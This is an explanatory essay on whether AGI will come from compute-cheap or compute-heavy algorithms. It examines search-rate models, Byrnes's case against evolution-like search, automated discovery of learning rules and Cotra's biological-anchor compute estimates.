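# Whether AGI Will Need Little Compute or Much, and How Cheap Experiments Affect the Pace and Spread of AI Progress

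## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters have long disagreed about how much computing power it will take to build one. Some expect AGI to come from a very large search or training effort that only a government, or a firm with a government's budget, could pay for. Others think it is more likely to come from an algorithm that needs little computing power, because researchers can test such algorithms quickly and a great many researchers can afford to. The disagreement affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It also affects policy, since governments can find giant data centres far more easily than they can find individuals with good graphics cards.

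### The argument in four steps

The case for the cheap path runs like this:

1. Algorithms that reach AGI with little computing power may exist.
2. For the same money and time, researchers can test a cheap algorithm more often than a costly one.
3. More people can afford to test it.
4. So the first AGI is likelier to come from a cheap algorithm than from a costly one, and progress will be faster and more widely spread than if every test were expensive.

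The first step claims only that an algorithm for AGI that needs little compute exists. Such an algorithm may still be very hard to think of. The usual evidence is the human brain, especially the cortex, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, treats as proof that important learning algorithms remain undiscovered. Critics reply that companies have put billions of dollars into AI, and that somebody would have found a way to build AGI with little compute by now if there were one. Byrnes grants that sudden, late breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of profit to be made, but he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. His examples show that people can take a long time to find a simple idea, but they don't show how likely that is for AGI.

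Step two is mostly arithmetic. A laboratory with $10 million can run ten tests at $1 million each, or ten thousand at $1,000. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, observed in 2020 that efficiency gains in general let researchers run more experiments in a given time and for a given sum, which is a little like having more computers. But this step assumes that the tests are informative. If an algorithm needs little computing power even at full size, researchers can test it at that size. If it needs a great deal, they test small versions and extrapolate, which can mislead them about scale-dependent innovations, meaning methods whose advantage grows with the computing power behind them.

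People were already arguing about step three in the 1990s. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, thought that the best supercomputers were approaching the brain's power, but that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make "one ersatz-human", so AI had to wait for cheap machines. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether funders should then fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a toy model. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for AGI in year 20, while ten researchers with the best machines the same budget could buy would have it in year 14. He still doubted that the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error. Discoveries depend on luck, he argued, "and luck depends on having enough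 lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed figures for how many trials AGI takes, what each trial costs, and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. Step three still depends on those figures. It also assumes that people try different things, since a thousand researchers testing the same idea are making roughly one trial.

Step four contains several conclusions that need separate support. Even the conclusion about which algorithm comes first holds only if designs that need little compute are not so much less likely to work that this cancels the advantage of testing more of them. The earlier steps leave out this condition, which a simple model of search rates can make exact.

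### AGI, compute and efficiency

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If they are right, the first AGI came from a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, and the prediction in step four about which path comes first was wrong.

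Other definitions are easier to check. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Byrnes means an AI that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. No system came close to doing that in 2025. Part of the argument holds under any definition. Even if a model that needed a lot of compute reached AGI first, a design that needed far less could follow, and it would matter how soon it came and who could use it.

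Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. (FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a machine's speed.) Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (Byrnes, 2021) discusses an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra that 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. That much compute is ten times what was used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and was the most compute-intensive AI project of that year.

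A result can get cheaper because better chips lower the price of each FLOP or because better methods reduce the number of FLOP it takes. An older argument relied on better chips. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised this "hardware argument" as the prediction that cheap processors as powerful as a brain will arrive by some date such as 2040, and that human-level AI will follow within 30 years. The claim about algorithms that need little compute relies on better methods instead, and some separate terms are needed to follow it.

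Compute efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers that amount. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of performance against training compute, where a better method shifts the whole curve to the left. Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10²⁴. The new method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match it, is three. A developer can use the new method to reach the old score with a third of the compute, or keep using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and get a result that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ with the old method.

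This picture is a simplification. As Epoch AI notes, much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, which would make the name partly wrong. The curve also need not shift by the same distance at every scale. A scale-dependent innovation might give a small gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a very large one at 10²⁴, in which case no single number describes the method's efficiency.

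### Four uses of compute

Developers spend compute on four things. *Experiments* test ideas, usually on small models. *Automated search* uses a program to do this testing, trying many candidate designs and keeping the best, as evolution did with brains. The *final training run* is the single large computation that produces the finished model. *Running the model* then takes more compute each time somebody uses it.

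News reports about the cost of AI tend to focus on the final training run, which can be a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate it from the experiments, training-data generation and unreleased models that come before it. Developers can also shift compute from one use to another. For example, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes how a developer can use more compute for training and less for inference (running the model), or the reverse, and get similar performance.

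In a hypothetical example, an automated search discovers design A, a new kind of learning algorithm, and researchers develop design B, a very large model, by hand.

| Use of compute | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10²⁴ FLOP (100 tests of 10²²) | 10²⁷ FLOP (10,000 tests of 10²³) |
| Automated search | 10²⁹ FLOP (100,000 candidates, each trained in full at 10²⁴) | none |
| Final training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
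| Running one copy for a year | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP |

At the 2019 price, the final training run costs $10 million for Design A and $10 billion for Design B. But the search that found A cost $1 trillion, about fifty times what B's developers spent on experiments and training together. A also costs ten times as much to run, so a firm that wanted to run a million copies might well prefer B.

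If a few researchers discovered Design A by insight, with no automated search, the total would fall to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $20 million. This is closer to what people who expect AGI to need little compute have in mind. Byrnes guessed in 2021 that a brain-like algorithm, once somebody understood it, would need as few as one or two full-length training runs, plus many smaller studies. Training AGI could therefore take little compute even if discovering the design takes a lot, so people who argue over whether "AGI will need little compute" need to say which they mean.

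### Two meanings of "compute-efficient path"

A good deal of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for two different things.

Sometimes the phrase refers to the steady improvement of today's language models, which learn from very large amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Developers find better methods and better data, so each year the same performance takes less compute. Yet algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, according to the title of one Epoch AI essay. When each FLOP achieves more, buying another is more attractive, so the largest training runs keep growing even as last year's performance gets cheaper. AGI could arrive on this path in the most expensive training run ever, and the path would still be "efficient" because the same result would have cost far more with older methods.

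At other times the phrase refers to an undiscovered kind of learning algorithm. Byrnes gives the boldest version. He expects that language models will never reach AGI and that their replacement will train from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could then afford to train it. He presents the hardware figure as a guess based on his views about what computations the brain performs, and does not defend it in the essay. Some companies are also looking for new approaches but make more modest claims. The Japanese firm Sakana AI (2026) announced a group to explore alternatives to scaling up current models, and said it would want systems with the data or energy efficiency of the brain even if scale alone were enough for AGI.

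These two ideas differ in how the saving in compute arrives, not in its size. In language models, it comes in many steps, and the richest developers use the improvements all along. Statistical estimates of this algorithmic progress vary a lot, but at threefold a year the savings multiply to a thousandfold in a little over six years. A new algorithm could bring a saving that large all at once, in a world that already has many times more chips than the algorithm needs. Researchers call this situation a hardware overhang.

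So evidence for one idea may have little bearing on the other. A fast measured trend in language models does not make it likely that an undiscovered brain-like algorithm is within reach, and Byrnes considers the existing curves of compute against performance irrelevant to the algorithm he expects. Someone who finds his prediction far-fetched can still accept that language models get several times cheaper to train each year. The second step of the argument also changes, because small tests of a language model are stand-ins for a much larger system, while a small test of Byrnes's algorithm would test the whole thing.

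### Why likelihood, pace and distribution can have different answers

Step four combines three claims, about which kind of algorithm is likely to reach AGI first, how much experiments that need little compute speed up research, and whether those experiments spread progress among many actors or concentrate it among a few. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Cheap experiments can speed up research and still lead to AGI that needs a lot of compute, because developers use small experiments to plan large training runs. For example, Byrnes believes that OpenAI fully trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, exactly once, with settings extrapolated from smaller studies.

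Cheaper experiments might also speed up research less than one would hope. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's reasoning that AI progress depends on experiments, which take compute, and that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each advance takes ten times as many experiments as the last, a tenfold fall in the price of an experiment only keeps research moving at its old speed.

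Distribution is the hardest of the three to infer from efficiency, because an efficiency gain lets more actors reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and also lets every actor, including those with the most compute, reach a higher level (the performance effect). Suppose a university can use 10²³ FLOP and a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, can use 10²⁶. If a new method makes both ten times more efficient, the university can do what used to take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lab can do what used to take 10²⁷. The lab still has a thousand times as much compute. The gain has spread the danger if some fixed level of ability is dangerous in anybody's hands. But it has done little to change how far the lab is ahead of everyone else, unless the lab invented the method and kept it secret, in which case its lead has grown. Copying does not reliably close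 the gap either. Epoch AI observes that labs with little compute copy labs with a lot, but that the copying can also go the other way, especially when the labs with little compute publish their models.

The people who use an algorithm can also be different from those who discover it. Only a very rich actor could have paid for the trillion-dollar search that found Design A, and at first only that actor would have it. If the code leaked, anyone with $10 million could train the same AGI.

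## The theoretical argument that designs cheap to test are found first

Hanson asked Moravec how many trials AGI takes and what they cost, but nobody has those figures. A simple model can still show how they affect whether cheap designs are found first, and how large a lead in number of tests cheap designs need before that is likely. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

### A model of search rates

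Divide the designs that might reach AGI into those that are cheap to test and those that are costly to test. In each class, researchers find working designs at a rate equal to the number of tests per year times the chance that a test succeeds. If successes come at random and the rates stay constant, then

P(cheap class first) = cheap rate / (cheap rate + costly rate)

For example, if cheap tests would produce three successes a century on average and costly tests one, the first success would come from a cheap test three times out of four.

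If 2,000 research groups each have $1 million a year and a cheap test costs $10,000, each group can run 100 tests a year, for a total of 200,000. A state that spends $10 billion a year on tests costing $100 million each can run 100. The state spends five times as much as all the groups combined, but the groups run 2,000 times as many tests. Designs that are expensive to test would therefore be found first more often only if each expensive test were more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed as a cheap one.

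| Chance that a costly test succeeds, relative to a cheap one | Chance that the cheap class comes first |
|---|---|
| The same | 99.95% |
| 100 times higher | 95% |
| 2,000 times higher | 50% |
| 10,000 times higher | 17% |
| 100,000 times higher | 2% |

A factor of 2,000 is a lower bar than it seems, because a costly test in this example costs 10,000 times as much as a cheap one. If every dollar bought the same chance of success in both classes, a costly test would be 10,000 times as likely to succeed, and the costly class would come first five times in six, because the state spends five times as much. Running more tests therefore helps cheap designs only if the chance of success rises more slowly than the cost of the test.

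The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so it can't be used to estimate how long the search will take. If one in 2 million cheap tests succeeds and one in 10,000 costly tests succeeds, the cheap class succeeds first 91% of the time, and the first success in either class takes about nine years on average. If both chances of success are ten times smaller, the cheap class still succeeds first 91% of the time, but the average wait rises to about 91 years.

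The formula also doesn't determine who makes the discovery. If the state spent its $10 billion on cheap tests, it could run a million a year, five times as many as all the groups combined, and would find the cheap design before they did five times in six. But it would need enough people to think of a million different things to try, and finding them would take a government longer than buying computers.

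### Duplicated work and shared findings

The example counts all 200,000 cheap tests as separate attempts. If 20 groups on average test each idea without knowing about one another, all the groups together make only 10,000 separate attempts, and the threshold falls from 2,000 to 100. In the worst case, all 2,000 groups test the same 100 ideas and make no more separate attempts than the state does.

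The expected overlap depends on how many ideas are worth testing. Groups that picked at random from a pool of a million ideas would cover about 181,000 different ones in the first year, so they would waste few tests. With a pool of 50,000, they would cover about 49,000 and have almost nothing new to test in the second year. Real researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so they overlap more than they would if they picked at random.

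If the pool of designs is finite, each failure should also lower researchers' confidence that the pool contains a working one. Someone who is 50% confident that a pool contains one working design should be only 17% confident after researchers have tested four-fifths of it and found nothing. This is a more exact version of the critics' reply that somebody would have found a way to build AGI with little compute by now. The strength of that reply depends on how much of the pool researchers have tested, which nobody knows. Researchers who follow fashions can spend billions of dollars and still leave most of the pool untested.

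Repeating a test can be useful because a single test can miss a design that works. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge et al., 2026) reports an extreme case from a task in which a simulated robot must pick up and place an object. The same learning program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting values. A group that ran it once would probably have discarded it. If a test has a one-in-three chance of revealing a working design, and three independent groups each test it once, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 70%.

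Publishing results reduces the overlap and helps everyone choose better tests, but the state can read the same papers as the groups. A finding that doubles the chance of success in both classes halves the expected wait and doesn't change which class is likely to come first. If a finding gives more help to designs that need a lot of compute to test, as a scale-dependent innovation would, those designs become more likely to come first, even if the finding came from experiments that used little compute.

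The formula also leaves out how often results arrive, which favours designs that are cheap to test. A group that runs 100 tests a year one after another gets a result every three or four days and can use each result to choose the next test. If the state's tests take three months each, it has to run 100 a year in four batches of 25, so it can learn from the results only four times a year.

### Byrnes's case against an evolution-like search

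The best-known proposal for a search that uses a great deal of compute is to imitate evolution by having a computer search for an intelligent algorithm with little human guidance. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, March 2021) argues that AGI is unlikely to be created this way.

Byrnes starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards through trial and error. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. Evolution is related to the brain in a similar way, as the outer algorithm. Byrnes argues against a particular version of this idea, in which the outer algorithm does most of the design work, its programmers do not understand what it has produced, and the inner algorithm can then work as an AGI by itself. He does not object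 to automated searches that adjust some settings in a design that people wrote, and he expects them to play a part.

Byrnes compares two rival projects. One buys a great deal of compute and runs a giant automated search for a learning algorithm. The other employs people to work out which data structures, operations and learning rules an AGI needs. The second project avoids the cost of the search, and Byrnes argues that its algorithm will also run faster. He allows that the first project could still win if people are not smart enough to design such an algorithm. In the search-rate model, this is the case in which human-designed candidates have almost no chance of success, so testing more of them hardly helps. Writing again in 2022, Byrnes accepted that in this case some government or company would eventually pay for the search, even if it cost trillions of dollars, but he doesn't think the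 design problem is that hard.

One of Byrnes's general reasons is that engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of simulated body plans. He also thinks automated design is best for algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, run for weeks on large computers and are based on fairly simple principles.

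The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that machine learning is unlike other kinds of engineering because it already relies on massive automated search. Training a neural network is such a search, he argued, and the trained networks had improved enormously while the training algorithms changed very little. Byrnes conceded some of this but pointed out that people had also kept inventing better outer algorithms, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

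Byrnes also thinks that an evolution-like project would have to solve the hardest problem twice. That problem is getting an AGI to keep building up its understanding of the world. The outer algorithm has to do this during training, and the inner algorithm has to do it by some other method once it is working alone. Programmers who had built such an outer algorithm would find it easier to leave it running while people use the system. Human learning works more like this, since people keep learning after they start work.

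#### How much a slow search can find out

The most directly relevant argument is that an outer algorithm can't learn much about which designs work if each test takes a long time. Suppose it starts each candidate from scratch, lets it learn all the way to AGI level, scores it, edits the design and starts again. Byrnes expects each of these runs to take at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year, so the algorithm would get few results.

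Picking the best of 25 candidates yields about 4.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The state in the earlier example runs four batches a year, so its picks would yield about 19 bits a year, though the scores themselves contain somewhat more. Byrnes thinks that dozens of bits are enough to tune the settings of a design that people wrote, but not to design a new learning algorithm from nothing. By comparison, the outer algorithm that trained AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing program, could use many gigabytes of experience. Byrnes also doubts that programmers would wait for years while the search made slow edits one at a time. They would look at each result, guess what had gone wrong and run small tests, and the project would turn into ordinary engineering.

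This is an argument against slow tests, not automation. An automated search yields far more information if it can run 200,000 tests that need little compute than if it can run 100 that need a lot. Reducing the compute needed per test therefore helps automated searches as well as human researchers.

The pseudonymous writer gwern complained that Byrnes had ignored a whole field of research on automated search. Gwern's examples included AutoML-Zero, which assembles learning programs from basic operations, and a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues. In gwern's view, the Co-Reyes search had invented temporal-difference learning, the sort of result Byrnes had called unprecedented. In this standard method, a program corrects its prediction of future rewards using its own later predictions.

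Byrnes answered that the search had contributed one formula, which he calculated contained at most 104 bits. Using the formula would first require writing what he guessed were thousands of lines of ordinary code. The researchers had also deliberately set up the search so that temporal-difference learning was among the options. This is a good answer to the claim that the search was the lead designer, but it does little to show that such searches will be unimportant. Byrnes did not say they would be, and he wrote that AGI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away, although he doubted it.

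Christiano agreed that research on learning how to learn had made weak progress. He took this as modest evidence that a fully automated approach would take longer, requiring something like 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, but did not conclude that it would fail. At the 2019 price of compute, 10²⁸ operations would cost $100 billion, which a rich state could pay, while 10³³ would cost $10 quadrillion, or about a hundred times the world's annual economic output. If the higher figure is right, nobody can take this route until compute becomes far cheaper or the search far more efficient.

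#### The running-speed penalty

Byrnes's other main argument is that an algorithm nobody understands will run slowly. When people write a program to sort a list, they and their tools can match each step to something the chip does well. An automated search over neural networks can't do this, because the network performs much the same operations whatever it has learned, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. If the algorithm needs a memory, the search has to build an imitation of one out of multiplications, even though the chip's own memory would be much faster. Byrnes expects the slowdown to be large, possibly a factor of hundreds or more, partly because he thinks an AGI will need several very different kinds of calculation.

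Christiano thought the penalty would be well below tenfold because developers can choose a type of network that suits their hardware, and the search can then learn to use the operations that run efficiently on it. He proposed making the question precise by finding the best fixed circuit that can do two unrelated jobs and measuring how much slower it is than a circuit for one of them. Byrnes found it hard to imagine a simple network inventing something like tree search, in which a program explores many possible sequences of moves, without an enormous loss of speed. He agreed that somebody could investigate this, but neither had measurements.

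The penalty affects discovery as well as use. If an automatically designed candidate takes ten times as much compute to run as it should, the same compute budget allows only a tenth as many tests. In the earlier example, the threshold would rise from 2,000 to 20,000. Byrnes mentioned that searching over low-level computer code instead of neural networks would avoid the problem, but he thought this was infeasible.

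### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Gwern also accused Byrnes of ignoring a well-known essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually work best, by a wide margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while but later holds them back. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton gives similar examples from Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

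Byrnes reads Sutton's essay as advice to write learning algorithms that can discover facts, such as that the queen is a valuable piece, instead of writing those facts into the program. He does not think Sutton is telling people to stop designing learning algorithms, and says that every success in the essay is a learning algorithm that people wrote. That is slightly wrong, since Sutton notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. But people did write its search procedure, so the example still fits Byrnes's reading. Sutton wants researchers to build in only general methods that can discover things, and people can still invent those methods.

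Sutton's essay gives a reason to doubt that designs cheap to test are found first. If the methods that use the most computation win, the chance of success rises with the size of the test, which favors designs that are expensive to test. However, Sutton doesn't say how fast it rises. He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which lets ordinary researchers run methods they couldn't afford before. A method could therefore win in the way he describes because machines became cheap, without any government paying for it early. This is close to what Moravec expected.

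### Learning rules found by automated search

Much of Byrnes's argument depends on his 2021 claim that humans had directly invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, rather than finding any of them through automated search.

Critics thought this was already wrong. GPT-3 can do a new task better after reading a few examples, an ability that came from training and that nobody programmed. Byrnes replied that this was too limited to be the kind of learning algorithm AGI needs, because GPT-3 cannot keep adding to its knowledge indefinitely without further training. Another possible counterexample was *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, which introduced a way to discover an entire reinforcement learning rule automatically, including what the program should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.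 Byrnes had allowed for exceptions of this sort, but said that as far as he knew they had not produced state-of-the-art results.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, published a learning rule in *Nature* that their computers had discovered. Human experts normally write such rules as equations. This one was a neural network that started with random settings, so at first agents (programs that learn by acting) could learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents played different games and used the shared rule to update themselves. The system repeatedly adjusted the rule to improve the agents' performance. One version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games and also worked on two sets of games that had not been used in its discovery. A later version, Disco103, was discovered using all three sets. On a number of difficult benchmarks, the discovered rules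 beat the best existing methods or were competitive with them.

Nobody chose what the rule should make the agents predict, so this is more than tuning a few settings. The researchers had to study the rule afterwards to find out what the agents were predicting. Some of the predictions identified important events, such as large rewards, shortly before they happened. One commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post had expected automated training to eventually shape how networks update themselves, and this is an early case.

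The project also avoided the shortage of information that Byrnes described. It calculated how each number in the rule had affected the agents' performance and could adjust all the numbers at once, many times within one agent's lifetime, rather than waiting for an agent to finish learning and recording a single score. There is now at least one competitive learning algorithm that people did not design, though they did design much else, including the agents, the games and the method for improving the rule. A rule for learning video games is also a long way from one that could learn to run a company.

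The search also did not need a government's budget. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is a little under 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the compute used for AlphaStar. It would have cost less than $300,000 at the 2019 price.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried a much smaller version of the same method. He replaced the human-designed games with 16 games generated from random neural networks, and spent about 616 GPU-hours on eight shared graphics cards. The resulting rule beat the untrained one on all 26 games he tested. It did worse than DQN, a human-designed algorithm from the 2010s, on most of them, including all six that people had designed. It also lost to Disco103 on five of those six. Gaspard could not tell whether this was because his games were too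 similar to one another or because the rule had too little training. So one person was able to test the idea, but could not determine whether it works. In the search-rate model, a test like this should count as only a fraction of an attempt.

#### Searches that use language models

A different kind of automated search edits ordinary computer code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this. A language model proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new programs, and the cycle repeats. The paper compares this process to natural selection. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses such as scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and speeding up matrix multiplication. DeepMind has since used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms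 as well. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a short summary on a teaching site, describes new algorithms for games in which players cannot see everything, and reports that they beat the best existing ones.

Searches like this avoid two of Byrnes's objections. He had thought it infeasible to search over code, but a language model has learned much of what programmers know by training on human code, so it can propose sensible edits and the evaluator has to supply far less information. The search also produces a normal program, which people can read and computers can run efficiently. This looks more like Byrnes's second project, with a machine doing some of the engineers' work, than like evolution.

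Li and colleagues applied the approach to three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and saved compute by testing candidates in stages. Each candidate first got a short training run. The better ones then got two runs, each four times as long, and only five finalists got three full-length runs. For one group of tasks, testing 230 candidates this way took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every candidate had received the full test. The 87 GPU-hours exclude the compute that others had already used to train the language model.

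The evolved programs did better than the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, but a lot of the improvement came from weak starting points. On nine tasks involving movement, the median gain was 20% when the search started from the researchers' own version of one algorithm, and 2.6% when it started from stronger public versions. In 16 of 17 cases for that algorithm, separate searches produced winning programs with a similar change, which makes learning less sensitive to extreme errors. This is good evidence that the change is useful, but it also shows how easily separate searches can make the same discovery.

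Access to automated search tools is fairly wide. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that such systems typically depend on very large private models and a lot of compute, and offers an open alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In most of the experiments in *DiscoGen* (2026), AI agents searching for better machine-learning algorithms had one GPU and 24 hours. The researchers dropped a few tasks from one set of experiments because the agents could not produce enough working attempts. Still, individuals can now afford to run automated search, as can companies with clusters, so it is no longer mainly an expensive method.

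### How the chance of success depends on cost

In the search-rate model, the dispute depends on how chances of success are distributed across cheap and costly designs, which the model cannot determine. The chance may rise smoothly with the cost of a test. If it grows with the square root of the cost, a test that costs 10,000 times as much is 100 times as likely to succeed, and in the earlier example the cheap class comes first 95% of the time. If it grows in proportion to the cost, the cheap class comes first 17% of the time. The two classes are equally likely to come first when the chance grows as the cost raised to the power of about 0.83, so a fairly small disagreement about the exponent can reverse the forecast.

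The relationship may have a threshold, a minimum amount of compute below which no design works. Tests that use less compute than that would fail no matter how many of them people ran. Byrnes thinks the minimum is low, judging from the brain. Someone who thinks general intelligence depends on sheer size would put it much higher.

Uncertainty about whether any cheap design works matters more than the number of tests. A forecaster might think there is a 40% chance that none does, and that otherwise a costly test is 100 times as likely to succeed as a cheap one. In the earlier example, that forecaster should give cheap designs a 57% chance of being found first. Doubling the number of groups from 2,000 to 4,000 would raise this to only 59%, while evidence that cut the 40% to 20% would raise it to 76%, still with 2,000 groups.

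## Estimates of the compute AGI needs, drawn from brains and evolution

Forecasters who want to know whether a design that needs little compute could work usually start from the brain. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood, an amount of compute that cost $10 million in 2019. All animals' nervous systems together performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP while evolution produced the human brain. At the same price, that would cost ten billion years of the world's economic output. The two numbers are so far apart partly because they measure different uses of compute. A lifetime of learning is like a final training run for an existing design, while evolution is like an automated search that starts from almost nothing.

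### Cotra's six hypotheses

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could raise annual world economic growth from about 3% to about 30%. She assumed that researchers had only the methods of 2020 and a few years to work on the problem. She weighted six hypotheses about the amount of compute, each with its own starting point in biology. She then forecast how fast compute would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend, to estimate when someone could afford the training run.

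| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed; feedback every 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | The amount of information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed; feedback every 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
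| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed; feedback once a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All nervous systems' calculations since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

Cotra gave most weight to the three neural-network hypotheses. They assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. She used existing trends to estimate how much training data a model of that size needs. Her biggest uncertainty was how much experience it takes to produce one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, but one learning to run a company might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether it was doing well. Increasing the experience needed per piece of feedback from 32 seconds to a year raises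 the estimate from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

The genome anchor is based on the size of the instructions for building a person, which fit into about 750 megabytes. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes this as a sign that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple. Cotra was more cautious. She calculated that if researchers could easily find designs that compact, they could have spent about $2.25 million to train a small model that learns new video games as well as a person does, but nobody had managed it.

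### The lifetime anchor and its 5% weight

The lifetime anchor depends on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much calculation the brain does. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra used 10¹⁵, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

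Cotra did not expect researchers to match this. AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text that GPT-3 trained on, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies useful assumptions, such as what a face looks like, and researchers would have to work these out or use compute to have the model learn them. Finally, Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tend to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make. Cotra settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median penalty of 1,000, which raised the estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP, or $10 billion at the 2019 price.

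Cotra then adjusted for the fact that nobody had already trained a transformative model. Her estimates for the lifetime anchor covered such a wide range that they left a real chance of AGI needing less compute than AlphaStar. But AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and companies would have spent much more for a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸.

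She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. A model much smaller than the brain might be enough, if it could learn from feedback every few seconds. Or researchers might get a brain-sized model to learn from vastly less data than existing trends suggested. She thought both were unlikely, because the first requires designs much more efficient than the brain's and she knew of no plausible way to achieve the second. The hypothesis also implied that AI's economic value could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions in a very short time, whereas most technologies improve gradually.

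### The evolution anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the number of calculations that all nervous systems did each second. Most of those calculations come from tiny worms called nematodes. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and she assumed that each does 10,000 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's human population does nearly as much, but for almost all of the time since the first neurons, there were far fewer people or none.

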